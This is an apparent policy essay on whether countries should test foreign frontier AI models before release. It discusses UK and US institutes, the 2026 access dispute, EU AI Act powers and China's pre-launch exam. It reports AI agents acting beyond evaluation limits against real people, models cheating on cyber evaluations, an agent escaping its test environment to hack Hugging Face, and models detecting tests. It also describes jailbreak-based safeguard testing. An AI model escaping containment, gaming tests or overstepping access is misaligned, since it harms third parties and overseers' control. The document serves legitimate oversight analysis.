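# Should countries test foreign AI models themselves before release?

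## What a government test involves and the four choices a country has

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, come mainly from companies in the United States and China. Most countries that use them have built none. Suppose hospitals, banks and ministries in one such country will start using a new American model next month to summarise patient records, screen payments and draft official letters. The developer has tested the model, and an American government centre may have too. The government of the deploying country (the country that uses the model but did not build it) can accept those results, or it can ask for access and run its own tests before release.

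A pre-deployment test checks a model's abilities, risks and safeguards before the developer releases it. Government bodies that run such tests, or study how to run them, are generally called AI safety institutes. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. The American institute, in the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name under which it signed its agreements with developers in May 2026. It is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of the page where its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out its mandate.

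### Inside a pre-deployment test

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's account of its first year, describes a form of preregistration. Before they get access to a model, staff write the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, and reviewers approve them, so that testing can start immediately. The institute also measures how people or older models do on the same tasks, because a raw score means little without a comparison.

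Then the developer hands over the model. AISI asks for two versions, the one the company plans to release and a "helpful-only" one that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests. It also asks for a way to turn the safeguards on and off, the ability to train the model further on examples it chooses (fine-tuning), and regular talks with the company's own testers, including access to their results. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company also gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. OpenAI also switched off the account bans that a real attacker would face.

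The next step depends on the risk. For chemical and biological misuse, AISI asks the model long sets of questions, and a second language model grades the answers using marking schemes written by experts. For cyberattacks, it uses "capture the flag" tasks, where the model must break into a target computer system and find a hidden piece of text. These tasks also show how the model behaves as an agent, using tools and working through many steps by itself. Some agent tests examine intentions rather than skill. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put pre-release versions of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, through simulations of work inside an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. To test safeguards, testers look for "universal jailbreaks", tricks that get past the model's refusals and filters on many different requests.

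AISI has organised this work in three tiers, a structure it called a work in progress. Automated tests come first. They take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and give only low confidence about what a skilled user could do with the model. If a result is surprising, testers spend one to two weeks on manual work, in which they try new attack strategies and specialists do some probing. If the model is a large jump on its predecessors, specialists play the attacker in full expert "red-teaming". Sometimes there is also a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as web search. This third tier takes several weeks, and a developer with a launch date may not wait for it.

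The findings go to the developer and to the testers' own government. Much less reaches the public because the results often contain sensitive material, according to the AI Security Institute. Even inside the institute, only people on a named list see each test, and each company and exercise has a code name. A country that deploys the model but is outside the arrangement may therefore learn little more than that a test took place.

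OpenAI has given the most detailed account of what testing can change before a release. AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, ahead of the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met about weekly. AISI would find a way past the safeguards, OpenAI would fix it, and AISI would try again. More than a dozen vulnerability reports led to product fixes, changes in how the company enforced its rules, and further training of its filters. In tests on the released version of ChatGPT Agent, CAISI found two flaws that could let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

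This is a developer's account of its own cooperation, so it should be read with some caution. But the fixes are specific, and nearly all of them concern the layers around the model. A government that tests a few weeks before launch can therefore expect better filters, but not a model with less knowledge of biology. It also doesn't get a certificate of safety, because AISI considered the science too young for an outside test to give confident assurance that a system is safe. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer still decides when to release.

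### What ordinary queries miss

A country without any agreement could open an account and send the model questions like any other customer. It would learn something about how the product handles the national language or the tax code, but much less about how dangerous the model is. If the model does not explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the information or is refusing to provide it. Limits on the number of queries can also leave too few answers for a statistical conclusion.

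Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort model access by depth:

| Access | What the tester can do | What it can show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None before release | Query the public product | How the product treats ordinary users | Safeguards hide the model's full abilities, and harm may come before the findings |
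| Black-box | Query the model before release, sometimes with refusals and filters off and its reasoning visible | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards that prompts can reach | Results depend on the tester's skill at prompting |
| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities behind each word, and fine-tune the model | More exact estimates from fewer samples, and behaviour that further training brings out | Testers could work out parts of the model's design |
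| White-box | Also read and alter the model's internal states | Behaviour that prompts alone never revealed | Highest risk that secrets or the model itself leak |

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Backdoors are hard to find from outside because no set of prompts can cover everything a user might type, and a tester who never types the trigger sees a normal model. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability calls for white-box access and full documentation. They also treat documents and time as separate needs, since a tester with deep access but only three days can do little with it.

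Actual tests fall furthest short on time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, but AISI and the evaluation company Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Twenty business days is four weeks, so the country whose hospitals switch over next month would need access now. With a longer window, testers may examine a different version from the one hospitals get, because developers keep changing a model until launch.

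Recent models can also notice that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, and deeper access may not solve this. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to a model's parameters and training logs is not enough. That may be too strong, since white-box tools do catch some behaviour that questioning misses, but the worry is real. When the AI Security Institute put an open-source agent in a sealed test environment, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together part of its research history, despite countermeasures.

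### Four choices

Trusting the developer's own tests costs the deploying country nothing and causes no delay. The company knows the model best, already has every kind of access and employs more testers than almost any government. OpenAI mentions over 5,000 hours of testing, some of it by outsiders, in three campaigns on its safeguards. The present American administration leans toward this approach at home. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The objection is that the company has a product to sell, and an outsider cannot tell whether it reported only its best runs or measured danger only with the safeguards on. The developers do not argue for this choice themselves. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI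 and UK AISI* (2025) credits governments with unique capabilities, especially in national security fields such as cybersecurity.

A country could instead rely on the institute of the home country, meaning the country whose law governs the developer. For an American model that is CAISI, and few governments could match its access and experience. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that by May 2026 CAISI had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, had run more than 40 evaluations, and was receiving model versions with weaker guardrails. Repeating these tests abroad looks wasteful, since instructions for making a pathogen are as dangerous in one country as in another.

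But CAISI works for the United States. Its mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and it looks for backdoors and foreign influence in the models of America's adversaries, which doesn't help a country with questions about American models. ABC News reports that CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, that it has no permanent leader, and that it has stopped publishing its findings. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior officials will answer to presidential advisers. Critics fear that politics will affect the results, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre money and influence. The more immediate problem for a foreign health ministry is that it cannot read the reports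 or the rules behind them. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not release it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted the next month.

The third choice is to test alone. The usual argument for this is sovereignty, but there are more practical ones. A state has information about its enemies, power grid and hospitals that it would not share with a foreign company or even an ally, and AISI describes the use of such secret knowledge as the particular advantage of a state tester. A country's own testers can also check things that nobody else has reason to check, such as whether safeguards work in its languages. They also answer to no other government, which has become a more concrete advantage since the United States briefly barred foreign users from two Anthropic models in June 2026 and Anthropic reportedly left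 Britain out of a pre-release test in September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes both events.

However, a country needs a lot of money and skilled staff to run its own tests. The AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, large computing resources and, if the American comparison is right, a budget of about $80 million a year. Most deploying countries have nothing close to that, and they would have to compete with developers for the same staff. Each additional tester also takes up the developer's staff time and creates another place from which secrets can leak, including working methods for getting past the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think that technical and legal controls can manage this risk. They may well be right about one or two experienced institutes, but this seems less likely with thirty new ones.

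The tests can also go wrong. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted beyond the limits of its evaluation. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the institute had given the agents internet access and disabled some of their cybersecurity safeguards to measure their full abilities. A country new to testing would have to take the same risks with less experience.

The remaining choice is to share the work, with several institutes dividing the tests, pooling the results, or testing one model together. The AI Security Institute argues for this because countries everywhere use the same systems: "There's no route to safe AI from one country acting alone". Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes further and imagines the institutes' cooperation growing into an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency,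 that would harmonise and monitor national rules. Sharing saves small countries most of the expense and saves developers from handling the same request from many governments.

Joint testing has a weakness that its advocates give little attention. Tests are more useful while they stay secret, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass them. AISI does not show its full methods even to its partner companies. The more widely a group shares a test, the more its members have to trust each other to keep it secret. The group also depends on whichever member has access to the models.

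### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments took up testing at a series of summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that called many AI risks inherently international and said developers of frontier models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. A smaller group of governments and companies agreed there that states should take part in testing new models before release. Britain announced its first such test early in 2024, the AI Security Institute reported that spring. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed safety commitments that included outside evaluation. Twenty-seven countries and the EU recognised that governments have a role in setting the thresholds at which a model's risks become unacceptable, and ten countries and the EU declared that their institutes would work together. Their cooperation became the international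 network of AI safety institutes (the Network), which first met in San Francisco that November. In September 2024, Belfield listed its members as Britain, the United States, Singapore, Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. Germany and Italy were not on the founding list, and Kenya attended the first meeting.

After that, the summits moved away from testing. The Paris declaration of February 2025 was mostly about inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. Late that year the Network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which drops the word "safety" and describes what the members can still agree to do together. The New Delhi summit of February 2026, officially called the AI Impact Summit, focused mostly on spreading the benefits of AI, especially to poorer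 countries.

Not all of the institutes founded in this period exist mainly to test models. Japan's opened in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology, and it writes evaluation and red-teaming guides for others to use. Korea set up its institute within a state electronics research institute in November 2024, and its work covers risk evaluation, policy research and cooperation with industry. Canada's institute, launched the same month, mainly funds and conducts research. France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, was set up in early 2025 to coordinate existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and the national testing laboratory, rather than as a new organisation. India announced a "hub and spoke" institute in January 2025 that spreads research across universities and other partners, with attention to Indian languages and conditions.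 All five are research and advisory bodies rather than regulators, so they get early access to a foreign model only if the developer agrees. Anthropic, an American company, signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's institute in October 2025 that covers joint work on how to evaluate models.

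## Access by agreement: Britain and the American developers

Britain is the main example of a deploying country that tests American models before release. AISI has no legal right to see these models and gets them only because the developers choose to share them. It also can't stop a release. Compelling companies to share their models would take legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

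Voluntary access has still led to a lot of testing. By April 2026 AISI had tested over 30 models, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament from Britain's AI minister (Narayan, 2026). The institute's public log, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026. It has no similar entry for Meta or xAI. In a May 2026 debate published by Westminster Brief, the government told Parliament that AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, but engagement could mean much less than a full test.

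### Why Britain tests what America also tests

CAISI has its own agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Most of the American models that AISI wants to see are therefore also available to a US government tester.

For a long time the two institutes treated this overlap as an advantage. In April 2024 they agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. Late that year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. As recently as July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

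The AI Security Institute set out its reasons for outside testing in October 2024. They included independence and the use of secret information, as well as more practical benefits. An outside tester may find weaknesses that the developer missed, and the methods improve when more teams work on them. Testing also helps a government see what is coming and prepare.

Most of this supports testing by anyone outside the company, including CAISI. But CAISI can't prepare the British government. If a model is about to make attacks on hospital networks easier, British officials need advice from people who have used it, know those networks and can speak freely to ministers. That seems to me the best case for a second test, and it is narrower than the institute's full list. AISI accepts part of this point, since it tries to pick areas where it won't duplicate others' work.

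### What the developers promised

The companies promised governments less than later complaints suggest. After the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British technology trade body techUK (2024) reported that several had "committed to government evaluations of their deep models". That wording doesn't specify which governments.

The companies' Seoul commitments of May 2024 are more specific, but less useful to Britain. The signatories agreed to consider, "as appropriate", the results of evaluations by independent third parties, their "home governments", and other bodies those governments think suitable. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the home government is the American one. If either company withholds a model from AISI at Washington's request, it can fairly say that it hasn't broken the Seoul commitments.

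In May 2024 a committee of MPs expressed "major concern" that AISI could not see developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. Computer Weekly traced the concern to Politico reports that some companies had not provided the access they had agreed to at Bletchley. The record on access since then is mixed. The table draws on AISI's log and two news reports, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

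| Date | Model | Access for AISI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Pre-deployment test, jointly with the US institute | AI Security Institute |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Pre-deployment test, jointly with the US institute | AI Security Institute |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | A pre-release snapshot | AI Security Institute |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | None before release | Jones |
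| Early September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Tested in the week of its release | Jones |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly none before release | Kelly |

Access can also come too late to be of much use, as with the few days AISI had for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The developers have spoken favourably of government testing in general. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of their work with the British and American institutes and described changes they had made as a result. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have signed partnerships with AISI, and Microsoft's covers tests of high-risk abilities and safeguards. Meta and xAI have said the least. In October 2026 MPs questioned Meta, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, about how they work with AISI, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*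 (2026). xAI has only its agreement with CAISI. The companies have not said in these statements what they would do if their own government objected to a foreign test, as happened in September 2026.

### Washington takes control of access

The dispute followed a summer in which the American government had begun to decide who could use the most capable models. The brief June ban on foreign users covered Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department worried that users could get around the models' guardrails.

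A less visible form of control began in July. Anthropic had been choosing for itself which organisations could use its Mythos cybersecurity model, through an initiative called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays a CNBC report that both partner lists now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

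Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, only to a set of American organisations. American bodies had vetted the model, but Anthropic had left AISI out for the first time. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". When the Financial Times reported the omission a week later, the Cabinet Office responded mildly, saying that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

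Anthropic and OpenAI released three more models on 22 September. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior American official's explanation to Politico: "Because they're American companies". The official added that Washington had treated all earlier frontier models the same way. The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model.

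The official's account is hard to reconcile with the record. AISI had tested pre-release versions of Anthropic's models in April, and it tested GPT-6 Astra in the same month as the request. Perhaps American agencies had always gone first, and nobody had noticed because Britain still had time to test afterwards. But a rule that they go first shuts Britain out if the company releases the model as soon as the American review ends.

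It is also unclear who decided to restrict access to Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes a White House order that led Anthropic to restrict access. Politico described a request that Anthropic appeared to have complied with. Anthropic declined to comment. The difference matters to countries trying to learn from the episode, because the remedy depends on whether the company or the US government was reluctant to give access.

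On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position after Narayan lobbied it privately. AISI could again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Reuters' account, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers may now give Britain early access without defying the administration, but they are not required to.

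Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1. Four models came out in that period, apparently without a British test beforehand.

Little is publicly known yet about what the restored access has produced. In late November AISI's log still listed no tests of models released since the reversal. This is weak evidence that no such tests took place, because the institute doesn't publish all its tests and can take weeks to write one up.

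### What AISI's tests have found and changed

AISI has published more about dangerous abilities than about changes to particular products. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September, in *Artificial intelligence update*, that AISI had found the length of cyber task a frontier model could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Most recent models were well ahead of that trend. In spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. In July the institute reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber evaluations, which makes all such scores harder to interpret. On 28 September, during the dispute and more than three weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, it published its finding that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

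Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment tests. The best documented are the dozen or more reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, which led to fixes before launch. I don't know of a case in which an AISI test delayed or stopped a release. The tests seem to improve filters and keep ministers better informed, and a sceptic could reasonably ask how much a country should pay for that. I think the warning about cyber abilities was probably worth more to Britain than any single fix, because the government can act on it whatever the developers do.

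Testing also has risks. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the figures behind the August disclosure. In 10 of the 122 runs of a cyber evaluation in July, AI agents took actions outside their task that targeted real people and organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about one in five of that model's runs. The other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found no such actions in the 44 runs of the other five models.

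Most of the 19 actions, however, came from one long effort by a single agent. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within its limits, although it also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. The investigation found no resulting harm, and AISI shut everything down within about an hour of noticing. But it noticed through general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the evaluation as it ran. In several cases, the agent failed only because a member of the public was alert.

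AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that by 1 October it had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of the work. Some of its most important tests were therefore on hold for most of September for reasons unrelated to Washington, although it did test GPT-6 Astra during that time. Even at a well-funded institute, one mistake can interrupt the riskiest testing for two months.

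### Capacity or a right of access

Some people conclude from the September dispute that a country needs its own testers. The home country's government openly put its own security first. A deploying country that had relied entirely on CAISI would have had no control over any test of Mythos 5.1, and might not have been able to learn the results of the American test.

The opposite lesson is that such testers are of little use without a right to access the models. Bloomberg calls AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, yet a single White House request cut off its access to new models from two leading developers. A smaller institute would have lost access just as fast, and its minister might not have regained it in 17 days.

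I find the second lesson more convincing for tests before release, but capacity still has value. AISI could keep studying released models, including open-weight ones, which nobody can withhold from it. In its tests this year, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. So a country with good testers and no access at all could still learn roughly what frontier models can do in this field, about half a year late. Developers also have a reason to cooperate with skilled testers, because they get expert attackers for free. I suspect AISI's skill helped Narayan's lobbying too, though neither government has said why Washington changed its mind.

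Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should depend less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of private testers and to research problems such as tracing AI agents' actions, where a body from neither AI superpower could act as an honest broker. These changes would make the institute less vulnerable to losing early access, but they wouldn't help a health ministry learn about a model due out next month.

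Others want the law to guarantee access, and the British government once seemed to be heading that way. In its reply to the MPs who had complained in 2024, it promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models and said it would put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. But the stated purpose of the statutory footing was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, so it may not have included a power to demand models.

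Britain still has no law on frontier AI. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in the country's protection, including the "lack of statutory powers for model access" and the lack of any power to restrict or halt a deployment. The MPs noted that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The campaign group ControlAI wants to go further by turning AISI into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards.

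The government has been vague. Narayan wrote to the committee in September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he was preparing amendments to a cybersecurity bill, but they concern how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches, not access to models. On 12 October he was due to argue in a speech that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. The same day, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), in which it said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

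A respectable argument supports AISI's caution. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes making AISI a regulator because that would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. A company that now hands over safeguard prototypes and internal rules, as OpenAI did, might be less open with an agency that could fine it or block its product. The think tank instead proposes a narrow bill on frontier safety that leaves details such as model access to more flexible technical rules, and a separate AISI that does the science. This would probably protect AISI's relationship with developers, as long as they believed in the separation.

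The harder objection is that the firms building most of the advanced models are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, as the committee observed. Parliament could make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain. That might well work on a developer that was merely reluctant, as some seem to have been in 2024. It would have been much less useful in September 2026, when a British statute would have conflicted with a request from the company's own government. The company could have satisfied both by not offering the model in Britain.

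## Access by law, and tests after release

The European Union can demand access to an AI model and restrict it, the two powers that British MPs found missing in November 2026. Both powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and cover any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) counts them among the most far-reaching powers that any government has claimed over frontier AI. Chinese law requires public chatbots to pass an examination before launch. When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek spread around the world in January 2025, governments without a usable AI law used other rules, mostly on personal data.

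### What the European Commission can demand

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, lets the Commission request the technical documents that developers must keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether a company is complying. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The office can also go straight to an evaluation to investigate a "systemic risk", roughly a danger of large-scale harm from one of the most capable models. It is most likely to do this after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

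Under the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the model's weights (its parameters), the source code, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for everything the developer's own employees can see. It may also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer can't watch what the testers do. On paper, this is much more access than AISI has described asking for.

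The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must first consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in the previous 12 months. That is sensible, but many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies that make them.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses these requests, or refuses access, can be fined under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In an emergency,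 the Commission can act on an apparent breach of the Act before it opens proceedings for a fine, and can even keep the model off the market.

A developer has to tell the Commission when it knows it is building one of the most advanced models, and it has to assess and reduce the risks, but it doesn't need permission to launch.

Most of the steps before a launch come from the code of practice. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a report on each new model's risks and safeguards by the time of release, although the full version can sometimes follow up to 15 business days later. They also normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model closely resembles one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and the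 others must show in some other way that they comply. So if a hospital in Lisbon switches to a new American model next month, officials in Brussels may already have read the developer's own account of it, but they probably won't have tested the model themselves.

### Four months of questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies received separate questions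 about copyright. If a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second one, and ignoring that can lead to a fine.

By October the questions had narrowed to two American companies. Over the summer an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In an interview reported in *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026), Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received binding requests.

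The Commission sent more questions in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

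There is no public sign that the AI Office has evaluated a model itself. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and asked experts how evaluations inside developers' offices might work. In the most serious cases so far, it had not moved past the first step after four months.

A different EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* describes a voluntary arrangement that took five months and followed an intervention by members of parliament. The Commission hasn't said whether its new powers helped. They may well have, since a company that expects a legal demand has a reason to agree first. Still, the EU got this access by voluntary agreement, much as Britain does.

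Staffing is part of the problem. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect. That was less than half the number of technical staff at AISI. In November, a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders asking for the full range of measures, from evaluations to market removal and fines. Perhaps their best point, according to Uuk's summary, is that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs people who can check those declarations.

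Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, thinks access alone won't fix this. Developers still partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they aren't required to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such choices so the AI Office can compare companies. The list would help most with developers' own reports. An office that ran its own tests would have to make the same choices itself.

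### Whether the Act reaches unreleased models

The inquiries have also exposed an important gap in the Act's coverage of testing before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the main duties on documents, testing and incident reports therefore begin only when a developer first offers the model in the EU. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, likewise told Euronews that "the AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity."

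According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), an unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower reading of the exemption. The Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face incident. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that another possible ground for enforcement is that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

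The official's version would be enough to investigate an escape, but it would do little to help a government examine a model that is still contained in the developer's data centre a month before launch. On either reading, Article 92 looks mainly like a power to test models after release.

The Commission has some arguments for starting earlier. The Act already applies in part to models in development, because the duty to give notice applies then. The emergency power to keep a model off the market would also be odd if the Commission could never examine a model before release, although that power might only be meant to stop further sales. The courts haven't ruled on these questions, and until they do, a developer has decent legal grounds to refuse an early test.

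### China's examination before launch

China requires a check before launch. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers almost any general chatbot. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). The rules don't cover laboratory research or tools that a company uses only internally.

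The provider does most of the testing, or pays someone else to do it. The provider then gives the regulator's local office the assessment, its test questions and its lists of blocked keywords. Officials put their own questions to the service, and the national regulator then decides whether it can open to the public. The regulator gets a working product and documents, but not usually the model's internals.

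The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but regulators use it in their reviews. The provider has to build three banks of questions and draw samples from them:

| What the test checks | Size of the bank | Smallest sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content in answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers are acceptable |
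| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

An answer fails the first test if it contains any of 31 listed risks. Eight come under "core socialist values". These include subversion, separatism and damage to the country's image, but also terrorism and obscenity. Nine more concern discrimination, five concern business misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and health. The last two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services such as medicine. The third bank includes questions about China's political system and culture that the model has to answer, partly so that it can't pass by avoiding politics altogether.

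A foreign health ministry would recognise some of this as safety. But none of the 31 risks is specifically about cyberattacks or pathogens, and the pass marks would be too lenient for them. A model could pass despite giving unacceptable answers to 100 questions out of 1,000, which may be tolerable if the answers are rude or biased but would be alarming if they explained how to culture a virus. The test also doesn't measure what a skilled attacker could do with the model after getting past its filters.

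The examination keeps foreign models out more than it tests them. The rules apply to any service offered to the Chinese public, whatever model it uses. The standard builds on a 2024 document that instructed companies using someone else's base model to choose one that had already been filed, which in practice meant a Chinese one. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China anyway. The regulator has therefore had little chance to learn how dangerous their models are, and China's procedure offers few lessons in how to get access to an unwilling American developer's models.

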